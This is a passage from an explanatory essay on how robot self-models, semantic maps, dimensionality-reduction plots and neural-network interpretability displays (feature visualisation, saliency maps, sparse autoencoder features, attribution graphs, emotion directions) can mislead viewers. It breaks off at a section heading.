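The mirror comparison is misleading because recognising yourself in a mirror means working out that the body you see is yours, and Hu's robot never had to do this. The software had already removed everything else from the image. Nothing in the network marks the body as the robot's own, either. An engineer could train the network on the joint angles and silhouettes of another arm and get an equally good model of that arm. The network is a self-model because the joint angles that the planner picks go to the motors of the body the network describes.

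Gamez objects more generally to treating a model of a mental state as the state itself. He notes that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold. By the same reasoning, a robot's program can model the robot's own body without having a sense of self.

Nagarjuna and Karnam (2026), in *The Sensation Modulating Network*, object that engineers build such models, including robots' models of their own bodies, "from outside the agent", whereas an animal builds its own through its body's engagement with the world. This objection fits the robots that learned from external cameras but applies less well to the 2006 robot, which inferred its body from its own movements and tilt sensors, although its designers decided which kinds of body the program could consider. Nagarjuna and Karnam are also arguing for a rival theory, in which a body's physics plays a large part in building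 a self-model.

Yurun Chen and colleagues make a more modest claim, defining the self operationally as the visible body whose configuration changes in agreement with the robot's internal state. By that definition their robot distinguishes itself from others, but it would fail to do so if two identical robots marched in step, facing the same way. The program judges one image at a time and ignores where each body stands and how large it looks, so both silhouettes would match the robot's joint angles equally well. A person in that position could raise a hand and see which body moved. The 2026 program has no procedure for choosing such a movement, whereas the four-legged robot of 2006 chose nearly all its movements to settle questions about its own body.

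## What do semantic maps show, of places and of meanings?

To fetch a mug, a robot needs to know which room is the kitchen and which flat surface is a table, in addition to having a model of its own arm and a plan of the walls. A semantic map of places records what kind of room or object is at each location. Researchers who study neural networks use the same term for a layout that puts items of similar meaning close together. Distance in this layout represents difference in meaning, so a cat appears near a fox, whereas a map of places would show the cat near the sofa where it sleeps.

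### Building a map while finding the way

To put a mug on the map, the robot must know where it was standing when it saw the mug. To know where it was standing, it needs a map. Programs for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) estimate both together. Raychaudhuri and Chang (2025), in *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI*, give the usual equations. The program predicts the robot's next position $x_t$ from the previous one and the motor command $u_t$, and it predicts what the sensors should report about each landmark $m_i$:

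$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_t) + w_t, \qquad z_t^i = h(x_t, m_i) + v_t$$

Here $w_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The difference between a real and a predicted reading is an error $e$. The program searches for the path and landmark positions that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, with more weight on more reliable measurements. Suppose wheel readings place a door 10.0 m down a corridor, camera readings place it at 9.4 m, and the camera readings have twice the weight. The best estimate is then (10.0 + 2 × 9.4) / 3 = 9.6 m.

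When the current view matches an earlier one, the program adds a constraint that the two positions coincide, and the correction spreads back along the whole path. This is called loop closure. In the square drive with 88-degree corners, a programmer had to specify that the robot was back at its start, whereas a SLAM program infers this from the resemblance between views. The inference can be wrong, and a map containing such a mistake may still look tidy. Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *3D Scene Graphs* that in a building with several floors, a program can match a place on one floor with a similar place on another.

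### A cell that is 49% chair

Next, an image-recognition network gives each pixel a probability for every label on its list. For each pixel, the program follows a ray from the camera to the distance a depth sensor measured and finds which part of the map that point falls in. Most maps for navigation are flat grids that ignore height, so a mug on a table and a shoe under it end up in the same cell.

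The robot sees most things many times, and the program has to merge the answers. *SemanticFusion*, a 2016 system by McCormac, Handa and colleagues (2016), in *SemanticFusion*, set the pattern that many later systems follow. Its map consists of small surface patches, and each patch stores a probability for each of 13 labels, all equal at the start. When a new image $I_k$ arrives, the program multiplies each stored probability by the network's new one and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

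$$P(l \mid I_{1..k}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(l \mid I_{1..k-1})\, P(l \mid I_k)$$

In a scan of an office, merging raised average accuracy from 43.6% for single images to 48.3% for the merged map, and from 57.1% to 60.0% with a better network.

Now take one cell that can only be a chair or a table, with even odds before the robot looks. Three independent views give "chair" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The products are 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108 for a chair and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.112 for a table, so the probability of a chair is

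$$\frac{0.108}{0.108 + 0.112} \approx 0.49$$

The drawing program picks the more likely label and paints the cell in the colour for "table". It would paint a cell with a 0.99 probability of "table" the same colour, so the colour doesn't show how certain the robot is.

Other merging rules are in use too, and on these three views they disagree:

| Rule | Chair | Table | Cell painted as |
|---|---|---|---|
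| Multiply the probabilities | 0.49 | 0.51 | table |
| Average them | 0.50 | 0.50 | (a tie) |
| One vote per view | 0.67 | 0.33 | chair |
| Keep only the latest view | 0.30 | 0.70 | table |

So the colour of this cell depends as much on the programmer's choice of rule as on what the camera saw.

A display could show doubt by fading the colour, but that would help only if the stored probabilities were trustworthy. Marques, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping*, found that multiplying the probabilities from each view, the most widely used rule, gave some of the least trustworthy results. The rule treats views as independent, but a network tends to repeat the same mistake from neighbouring positions. If fifty nearby views each give a table a probability of 51%, multiplying them gives 88%. In the chair example, if the robot pauses and the camera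 records the third view five times instead of once, the probability of a chair falls from 49% to 3%.

Making the image network's confidence more accurate hardly improved the map's. Marques and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, counting every kind of object equally. For one network, the gap was 0.124 in the images and 0.451 in the finished map. After they corrected the network's confidence on images, the gaps were 0.114 and 0.450. When they adjusted the network to suit the map instead, the map's gap fell to 0.176, but the gap in the images rose to 0.546. Confidence that is accurate for a single image is evidently wrong for the map, which multiplies the confidences from hundreds of images.

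### Labels that nobody listed in advance

*SemanticFusion* was limited to 13 labels. Newer maps often store, at each location, a list of numbers that a network such as CLIP has computed from an image. These networks also turn phrases into lists, and their training brings the list for an image close to the list for a fitting caption. A program can then compare the stored lists with the list for any phrase a person types. Raychaudhuri and Chang call such a map open-vocabulary, because in theory it can be used to find any object, and they describe its contents as implicit, because no single number in a cell has a meaning of its own.

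Such a map can be drawn only after someone enters a phrase to search for. The usual display is a heat map, with the cells that best match the phrase in red. Some cell always matches best, even when the object is absent. In an office without a fire extinguisher, the phrase "fire extinguisher" might score 0.24 at a red waste bin and 0.18 everywhere else. If the colour scale runs from the lowest score to the highest, the bin will be bright red and the rest of the office dark blue. A fixed scale would look duller, but it could show that nothing in the office matches well.

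### Rooms, objects and lines between them

A scene graph goes further from the floor plan. It is a network of nodes, which stand for things and places, and edges, which stand for relations such as "on" or "next to". *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes the move from dense metric maps to such graphs as a significant advance in robotics. Rotondi and colleagues define a 3D scene graph as

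$$\mathcal{G} = (\mathcal{V}, \mathcal{V}_g, \mathcal{V}_f, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{E}_f, [\mathcal{L}])$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of nodes and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of edges. $\mathcal{V}_g$ ties each node to the points it occupies in a 3D map, and $\mathcal{V}_f$ and $\mathcal{E}_f$ hold attributes, such as a material or the angle of an open door. $\mathcal{L}$, which is optional, sorts the nodes into layers, typically building, floor, room and object. A drawing usually stacks these layers above the scanned rooms, with lines running down to the furniture.

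The lines in such a drawing all look alike, but they can come from very different sources. The edge from a mug to a table may come from measured positions. The edge from a light switch to a lamp usually can't, because, as Rotondi and colleagues note, seeing a switch gives little evidence of which light it controls. Some systems use a language model's general knowledge to fill in relations like this. Others add "blind nodes" for objects the robot has not seen but that are likely to be there, given what else is in the room. A kettle in the drawing may therefore be one the camera never recorded. The drawing would still show the robot's state accurately, since that state includes a kettle even if the kitchen has none.

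Uncertainty is mostly missing from the graph itself as well as from the drawing. According to the survey, most programs keep a single estimate of the world, and few record how uncertain a label is or whether it has changed between visits.

### Does the planner read the map?

In a modular robot, one program builds the map and another searches it for a path, and both can use the same array of numbers as the display. The planner may need very little of that array. Several systems in Raychaudhuri and Chang's survey use the fast marching method, which simulates a wave spreading from the goal across the free cells and records when it reaches each one. This method needs only the location of the goal and of the free cells, so relabelling every sofa as a bookcase would not change the robot's path to the sink.

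Other robots have a single network that turns camera images into movements. Some of these networks build an internal map, but its cells hold learned features instead of labels, so people need a decoder to see the map. If the decoder produces a recognisable floor plan, that plan is subject to the same doubts as the decoded frames of V-JEPA 2.

With scene graphs, the connection to planning is often closer. *Open-Set 3D Scene Graphs for Field Robotics* (2026) notes that many systems include a layer for free space, so that the robot can plan and follow its route within the same semantic map. In SayPlan, which Rotondi and colleagues describe, a language model searches the graph for the relevant rooms and objects and writes a plan, and a standard shortest-path program turns the plan into a route. The language model gets the graph as text, in a nested list of names and values. The text for a large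 building can exceed the model's input limit, so many later systems pass on only the part that seems relevant. Someone viewing the whole graph on a screen may therefore see hundreds of objects that the planner did not receive.

Rotondi and colleagues conclude that builders often construct rich graphs, but the robot uses only a small part of them. When it picks things up, it uses the graph mainly to locate the object. As a future use, they give the example of a metal bottle that the robot filled earlier. If the graph stored the label "full", the robot could respond by gripping harder and not tilting the bottle.

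The probabilities hidden by a solid colour can also affect how well the robot performs. When Marques and colleagues gave a simulated robot a better-calibrated way of merging labels, it found a named kind of object more often, although its object-recognition network was unchanged. A viewer who saw only the most probable labels would have struggled to explain the improvement.

### Sixteen animals on a grid

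The classic map of meaning dates from 1989, when Helge Ritter and Teuvo Kohonen arranged 16 animals on a grid. They described each animal with 13 attributes, each set to 0 or 1. *Binary-based similarity measures for categorical data and their application in Self-Organizing Maps* (Lourenço, Lobo and Bação, 2004) reprints the table of attributes. A cow, for example, is big and has four legs, hair and hooves.

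Kohonen's method, the self-organizing map, starts with a grid of units, each holding a list of 13 numbers of its own. At each step the program does two things:

1. It takes an animal $x$ and finds the unit $c$ whose list $m_c$ is closest to it.
2. It moves that unit's list towards the animal, and moves the lists of nearby units too, though less:

$$m_i(t+1) = m_i(t) + h_{ci}(t)\,\big[x(t) - m_i(t)\big]$$

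The factor $h_{ci}$ is largest at the winning unit and shrinks with distance on the grid. If every unit has 0.5 for "hooves" and the animal is a horse, which has a 1, a factor of 0.4 moves the winner to 0.7, and a factor of 0.1 moves a unit further away to 0.55. As training goes on, the affected area shrinks. Step 2 resembles how Linåker's program adjusts its table of concepts, except that his program moves only the winner. Here the neighbours move too, so similar animals end up close together, with birds in one part of the grid and mammals in another.

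The training rule uses the distances on the grid, so shuffling the units before training would produce different lists of numbers. There is therefore more reason to count this arrangement as part of the machine than the screen layout in Aleksander's simulations. After training, though, the program finds the closest unit by comparing the lists, and it no longer needs information about which units are neighbours.

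*Haykin Chapter 9*, a set of lecture slides by Choe (2012), shows two versions of the animal map. One labels only each animal's best-matching unit. The other labels every unit with the animal it responds to most, so it looks like a political map, with territories and borders. Sixteen animals can have at most 16 best matches, so on a 10 by 10 grid, the size that Ritter and Kohonen used, at least 84 of the second version's 100 labels belong to units that are no animal's best match.

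The even spacing of the grid also hides how large the differences are. A dove and a hen, which differ in one attribute, flying, could sit on adjacent squares, but so could an owl and a cat, which differ in five. *On the Similarity of Eagles, Hawks, and Cows* proposes having the program copy the movements of the units' lists during training into a separate two-dimensional picture, so that clusters draw together and gaps open between them.

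Much of what the map shows comes from the people who wrote the table. Owls and hawks have identical attributes, as do horses and zebras, and only the animals' names, which Ritter and Kohonen added to the lists, keep them apart. Birds and mammals are so clearly divided partly because four of the attributes separate them (two legs, four legs, feathers and hair). The measure of similarity also matters, and Lourenço and colleagues compare a dozen. If attributes that both animals lack count as similarities, a dove is more like a cow (0.38) than like a tiger (0.31). If only attributes that both animals have count, the dove scores zero with each.

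The self-organizing map may contribute less than its reputation suggests. In *A note on self-organizing semantic maps*, Bezdek and Pal (1995) plotted 13 animals with simpler methods, including principal component analysis, and reported that these plots held exactly the same qualitative information as the self-organizing map.

### When alike means nearby

Robots have also used self-organizing maps for places. Nehmzow (1992), in *Experiments in Competence Acquisition for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, trained such maps on what two small robots sensed or did as they drove around, and the robots could then recognise locations. As with Linåker's concepts, though, points close together on such a map represent similar signals, not necessarily nearby places.

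In a different experiment, similarity did give the right layout. Pierce and Kuipers (1997), in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, simulated a robot with 29 sensors and a learning program that did not know what any of them measured. (They were 24 distance sensors in a ring, one of them broken, plus a battery gauge and a four-part compass.) While the robot wandered at random, the program kept track of how much each pair of sensors differed on average:

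$$d_{ij}(t) = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{\tau=0}^{t} |x_i(\tau) - x_j(\tau)|$$

Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall and give similar readings, so the program could use measures like this one to group the sensors and work out their physical layout. The same approach would probably reveal the swapped cables on the toy robot, because the left and front-left readings would fit better if they were exchanged. It works because the world is mostly continuous and the sensors sit in a regular ring, and similar conditions are not guaranteed for word meanings or the hidden units of a network.

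### Why a flat map must distort

A flat page can't accurately show all the distances between four of Ritter and Kohonen's animals, because the four are equally far apart. The cow, the lion, the dog and the cat each differ from the other three in exactly four attributes. The lion and the dog, for example, differ in whether they are big, are medium-sized, have a mane and like to hunt.

The cow, lion, dog and cat cannot all be drawn 4 cm apart on a flat page. The cow, lion and dog fit on the corners of a triangle with equal sides, but the only point equally far from all three is the middle of the triangle, which would put the cat 2.3 cm from each. If the four go on the corners of a square with 4 cm sides instead, the diagonals are 5.7 cm long. In three dimensions they would fit on the corners of a pyramid with four triangular faces, but five equidistant points would not fit. A network's inner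 state can have thousands of dimensions, with room for thousands of points that are all equally far apart.

Every method of flattening therefore has to give something up. In t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, the first thing to go is the size of large distances. The program converts the distance between each pair of points $i$ and $j$ in the data into a number $p_{ij}$, which is high for close neighbours and almost zero for everything else. It adjusts the scale around each point, so that points in sparse regions have about as many neighbours as points in dense ones. For the positions $y$ on the page, it computes

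$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

and then moves the points around to make the $q$ values match the $p$ values, by reducing

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Two neighbours that the plot has placed far apart, with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.01$, add 0.23 to this loss. A pair with $p$ near zero adds almost nothing wherever the plot places it, and affects the loss only through its contribution to the total in the formula for $q$. Minimising the loss therefore strongly favours keeping neighbours together but does little to make the gaps between groups accurate.

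For our four animals on their own, the loss is lowest when all four lie on the same spot, because four points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another only if that distance is zero. A plotting program that stretches its output to fill the window would then magnify any tiny differences that remained.

UMAP, by Leland McInnes, John Healy and James Melville (2018), links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to closer ones. It then arranges the points on the page by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart. It is usually faster than t-SNE on large collections, and its plots need the same caution.

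### Do these plots mislead?

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), by Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas and Ian Johnson, gave many readers their first warning that t-SNE maps can mislead. It showed maps of artificial data with known structure. A tight cluster and a loose one came out about the same size, the distances between clusters were often meaningless, and with some settings random noise formed convincing clumps.

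The sharpest dispute is in biology, where researchers use these plots to sort cells by gene activity. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that flattening such data to two dimensions distorts it so badly that the shapes are arbitrary. They trained a network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant, and by their measures the result preserved the data's structure about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

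Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that those measures were inadequate. They checked how many of a cell's nearest neighbours in the data were still its neighbours in the plot, and how well a cell's neighbours in the plot predicted its type. They found that t-SNE and UMAP did much better than the elephant on these tests, but agreed that the plots do not preserve distances.

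Both sides' evidence fits the t-SNE loss, which rewards keeping neighbours close and gives little weight to everything else. The sizes of the clusters and the gaps between them are therefore not worth interpreting. A reader can reasonably use such a plot to guess which states of a machine are alike, then check the guess against the original numbers. Pitsillos and colleagues could have tested the transitions they saw in their robot arm's t-SNE plot by listing the nearest neighbours of each 50-number code.

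### An atlas of activations

Shan Carter, Zan Armstrong and colleagues combined such a layout with pictures in *Activation Atlas* (2019). They ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and recorded the activations of one layer at one random position in each photograph as a list of numbers. They used UMAP or t-SNE to place the lists on a plane, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell. They then drew an icon for each average by feature visualisation, which generates an image that would produce a given activation. Across the resulting map, the icons change gradually from fur to feathers, and then to leaves.

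Each icon stands for an average that no photograph may ever have produced, and the smooth transitions come partly from the averaging and the layout. But the atlas also led to testable predictions. An icon near those the network associated with great white sharks looked like the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". That result would hold even if the layout were wrong, because it depends on the icon, not its position.

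### A world map from a language model

The two senses of "semantic map" meet in language models, which get information about places only from text. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and recorded the activations at the end of each name. They trained a probe to turn each list of activations $a$ into a latitude and a longitude:

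$$(\text{latitude}, \text{longitude}) = W a + b$$

For the largest model, the probe accounted for roughly 90% of the variation in the coordinates of places it had not trained on. A dot plot of its predictions showed easily recognisable continents.

Part of the map came from the probe, which learned $W$ and $b$ from real coordinates and so could stretch, turn and shift whatever arrangement it found until it fitted a standard map. When Gurnee and Tegmark left entire regions out of the training data, the probe tended to put the missing places in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. They suggested that the model has learned how places lie relative to one another, while the probe memorises how to convert this into human coordinates. If so, the probe does the same job as Linåker's drawing program with its table of sensor distances. The map also does not show whether the model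 uses any of this spatial information when it answers a question about geography.

### Streets that cannot exist

A year later, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns, and drew a map from one of the networks. Given a start and a destination, the networks produced legal turns almost every time, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations in most cases.

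The researchers then reconstructed the street map that the routes implied. If a network's route turned east at a junction with no street to the east, the reconstruction had to add one. The resulting map had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that crossed whole neighbourhoods. Occasional errors alone would not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at a similar rate to routes from the true map, the reconstruction still looked much like Manhattan.

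One reason for the false streets is that the networks did not reliably treat two routes to the same junction as equivalent. A network's next turns could depend on how it had reached the junction, although the streets open to a driver there are the same either way. This also made detours harder to handle. When the researchers forced a detour on about 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the network trained on shortest paths fell from nearly all to about two thirds. A network trained on random wandering did much better, probably because its training covered far more of the city's out-of-the-way places.

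The researchers built the Manhattan map from the networks' outputs, not their activations, so it is strictly a display of behaviour. This is why it could reveal a fault that the probe missed. The probe read one position at a time, and its answers could be right at every corner even if the corners did not fit together into a coherent street map.

Gurnee and Tegmark's models are now several generations old, and Vafa's networks were small and learned only routes, so both results are weak evidence about the geography in current systems. But other work has also found a network that predicts well without a coherent model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets, which it learned to predict very accurately. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, and fitted a formula to its answers. The formula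 was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. A plot of the predicted orbits would not have shown this, because the orbits were accurate.

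## What do displays of a neural network's features and circuits show?

Accurate predictions, such as those of the planets' orbits, don't show how a network reached them, so researchers also try to draw the steps between input and output. Many look for features, which are units or directions in the network's activity that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as feathers or French text. Features that work together on a task form a circuit.

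### A picture that excites one unit

Feature visualisation makes an image of what a unit responds to. A program starts with random noise, works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, changes the pixels so that the activation rises, and repeats this many times. It is looking for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a_u(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the activation of unit $u$ for image $x$. The regulariser $R$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural, for example because neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and $\lambda$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Without it, the search tends to end in fine speckle that excites the unit but means nothing to people. With it, the screen may show feathers or a dog's snout.

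The regulariser can also add things to the picture that the unit doesn't respond to. If we treat the toy robot's eight distances as an image, the search for unit A's strongest input drives the three left-hand distances to zero. The other five have no effect on unit A, so they keep their random starting values. If we also penalise differences between neighbouring sensors, the search can remove the whole penalty by setting all eight distances to zero. The picture then shows obstacles touching the robot on every side, though unit A responds only to those on the left.

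### A feather unit that draws doughnuts

Viewers usually take such a picture as a guide to what the unit does with real photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which it is no guide at all. They took a standard image-recognition network with a unit $F$ for feathers and a unit $D$ for doughnuts. They then trained a classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images from any stage of feature visualisation, which was easy because those images start out as noise. Finally they wired up a new unit $N$, in outline like this:

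$$N = \text{ReLU}(D - kE) + \text{ReLU}\big(F - k(1 - E)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $k$ is a large constant. On a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $N$ responds to feathers. During visualisation, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and the program draws a doughnut. When the researchers applied this circuit to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A small change to the circuit made the visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

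Few people would rig a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one. They compared its activations, layer by layer, for photographs of a category and for the visualisation of that category. On their scale, 1 means that the activations for a visualised cat, for example, are as similar to those for photographs of cats as the latter are to one another, and 0 means that they are only as similar as those for photographs of something else. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Low scores in the earliest layers don't discredit a visualisation, because it can have odd colours and textures and still show the right object. But the low scores continued into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects.

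They also proved that the method has a limit no regulariser can remove, because knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its other values. Suppose a variant of unit A stays at 0 until the average nearness on the left passes 0.9, then climbs steeply to 1. Both units reach their maximum when the left-hand distances are zero and their minimum when nothing is in range, so their visualisations could be identical. Yet beside our wall, unit A gives 0.75 and the variant gives 0. For neural networks in general, no way of reading the two extreme images can guarantee a better prediction of a unit's output than guessing the midpoint between its minimum and maximum.

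This is a worst-case result, and the units in a trained network may behave better than the ones in the proof. Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful for exploring, as long as researchers confirm their findings by other means. With the activation atlas, for example, researchers got the idea for the baseball test from an icon and confirmed it with a photograph.

### Bright pixels

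A saliency map shows which parts of one particular image affect the network's answer. In its simplest form, the brightness of the map at pixel $i$ is

$$S_i = \left| \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

where $y_c$ is the network's score for answer $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of the pixel. The program gets all these gradients in a single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses. For a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the dog might light up on a dark background.

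The map shows where a tiny change would alter the score most, not what produced the score. Unit A gives equal weight to its three sensors, so its map highlights the robot's left side even in an empty room. Suppose instead that unit A doubled the average nearness and capped the result at 1. Beside the wall, its activation would already be 1, so small changes would have no effect and the map would be blank, even though the wall caused the activation.

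In 2017, Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a remedy called integrated gradients. The program starts from a neutral input, moves gradually to the real one, and adds up the gradients on the way. If the neutral input is "nothing in range", the three left-hand sensors get 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, which add up to the unit's activation of 1. But these numbers depend on the neutral input, which somebody has to choose.

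In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A saliency map that depends on what the network has learned should change substantially when this is done. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative values during the backward pass, still produced nearly the same outline of the object after the later layers had been randomised. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without any training. A viewer who saw the outline of a bird in one of these maps might well conclude, without good evidence, that the network had found the bird.

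Sundararajan and Taly replied to an early version of this criticism, which included integrated gradients. They said the comparison had ignored whether values were positive or negative, and had counted pixels that get a zero from any network because they match the neutral input. After correcting both problems, they found no correlation between the maps from random and trained networks. They conceded that it was less clear how viewers would interpret the difference. Their reply doesn't answer the criticism of guided backpropagation, which other researchers found partly reconstructs the input image. By 2023, Geirhos and colleagues thought the field understood the reliability of saliency maps fairly well, and much better than that of feature visualisations.

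### Labels for directions

Both methods work best when each unit responds to only one thing, but many units respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts, is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. For example, two units can represent three concepts if each concept is a direction on a plane and the directions are 120 degrees apart. Each unit then responds to at least two of the concepts. As long as no more than two concepts are present at once, a program that knows the three directions can still tell which.

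A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of directions $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that is never negative:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

The first part of the loss $L$ rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so most strengths are zero at any moment. The autoencoder that Pitsillos and colleagues used on their robot arm compressed 256 numbers into 50, but a sparse autoencoder usually turns a list of numbers into a much longer one that is nearly all zeros.

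The usual display has a panel for each feature, which is a direction in the network's activations. The panel shows the passages of text on which the feature was most active, with the relevant words shaded, and often the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce. The short label at the top, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", is written by a person or another language model and is not part of the network.

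A label based only on the strongest examples can be too narrow. If a feature was active at 50,000 places in a collection of text and the panel shows the top 20, the label is based on 0.04% of them. Unit A's strongest responses would all come from tight spots where something was very close on the robot's left. A viewer might label it "squeezing through a gap", though it also responds at 0.75 to an ordinary wall. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found neurons whose top sentences seemed to share one theme in one collection of text and a different theme in another.

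One fix is to show weaker examples too, as Anthropic's 2023 panels did by sampling from several ranges of activation. Another is to treat the label as a prediction and test it. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had one language model label another model's neurons, then tested whether a neuron simulated from each label would be active in the same places as the real one. Jing Huang and colleagues checked the labels that had scored best and still found many errors.

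Researchers can also test a feature by raising its activation. In 2024 Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest normal value, and the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output in a way that fits its label, although such a large increase reveals less about what the feature does at its normal level. Even a display of every feature found can leave out some of the model's concepts, because sparse autoencoders can miss concepts unpredictably.

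### A graph of one answer

Panels show features one at a time, while an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one answer. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a running list of numbers for each token. In every layer, attention copies information between tokens, and the MLP, an ordinary small neural network, processes each token's list separately.

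Ameisen and colleagues built a "replacement model" by training a substitute for all the MLPs, made of features that resemble those of a sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to every later MLP output. For a small 18-layer model, the largest version had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original half the time, on a test that left out easy cases.

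Half is too low for an explanation of a given answer, so for each prompt the researchers add the difference between the real and rebuilt MLP outputs back in as error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from every other. The error terms force the adjusted model to reproduce the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. The researchers therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether the effects agreed with the graph. The effects generally agreed in broad terms, with some deviations.

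The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The edge from a node $s$ to a node $t$ has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the activation of $s$ times the weight of the connection. In the toy robot, the three left-hand sensors would have edges of 0.24, 0.27 and 0.24 to unit A, which add up to its 0.75. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one of them simply stops there.

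The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers explore it in an interactive viewer and group similar features by hand into labelled boxes.

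In one example, the model reads "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and continues with "DAG". The simplified graph shows three paths rising from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" in the prompt at the bottom to the answer at the top. Each path passes through features for producing that word's first letter in the right position, and all three meet at features for saying "DAG". Other features for being inside an acronym also support the answer. A reader can see at once that the model assembles the acronym from the words' first letters. It can't have memorised the acronym, because the organisation is fictional.

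"National" has almost no influence in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which they froze. Their graphs show the information that attention moves between tokens, but not why attention moves it there. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic partly filled this gap. How much one token attends to another depends on a score that multiplies the two tokens' lists together, so researchers can split the score into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at each token.

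The acronym graph is unusually simple. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Two months later, the company released the tools for use on open models, and its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's steps.

### Emotions on a map

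Researchers can also choose the concepts in advance. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral text. This gave one direction per emotion, and they could then plot how strongly any passage activated each direction.

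In a UMAP plot, joy is near excitement and grief is near sadness, and the emotions form ten coloured clusters that Claude itself named. In a plot by principal components, the first axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and the second roughly from calm to intense ones. For the 45 emotions that a study of people also covered, the first axis correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and the second at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and expect that the emotion words alone might produce a similar layout. These plots are therefore weak evidence of anything specific to how the model uses emotions.

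Their interventions are better evidence. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity using Elo, a rating system from chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, the model's own character or somebody in a story. For example, when a user says they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, the "terrified" direction becomes more active than it does for 1,000 mg, though nobody in the conversation has expressed fear. Readers could therefore easily mistake a chart of these directions over a conversation for a record of the model's changing mood.

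The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and trained a probe that seemed to find one. In test dialogues, it identified a character's unexpressed emotion at a rate well above chance. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The researchers stress that none of their findings implies that the model feels anything.

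### Activations rewritten as prose

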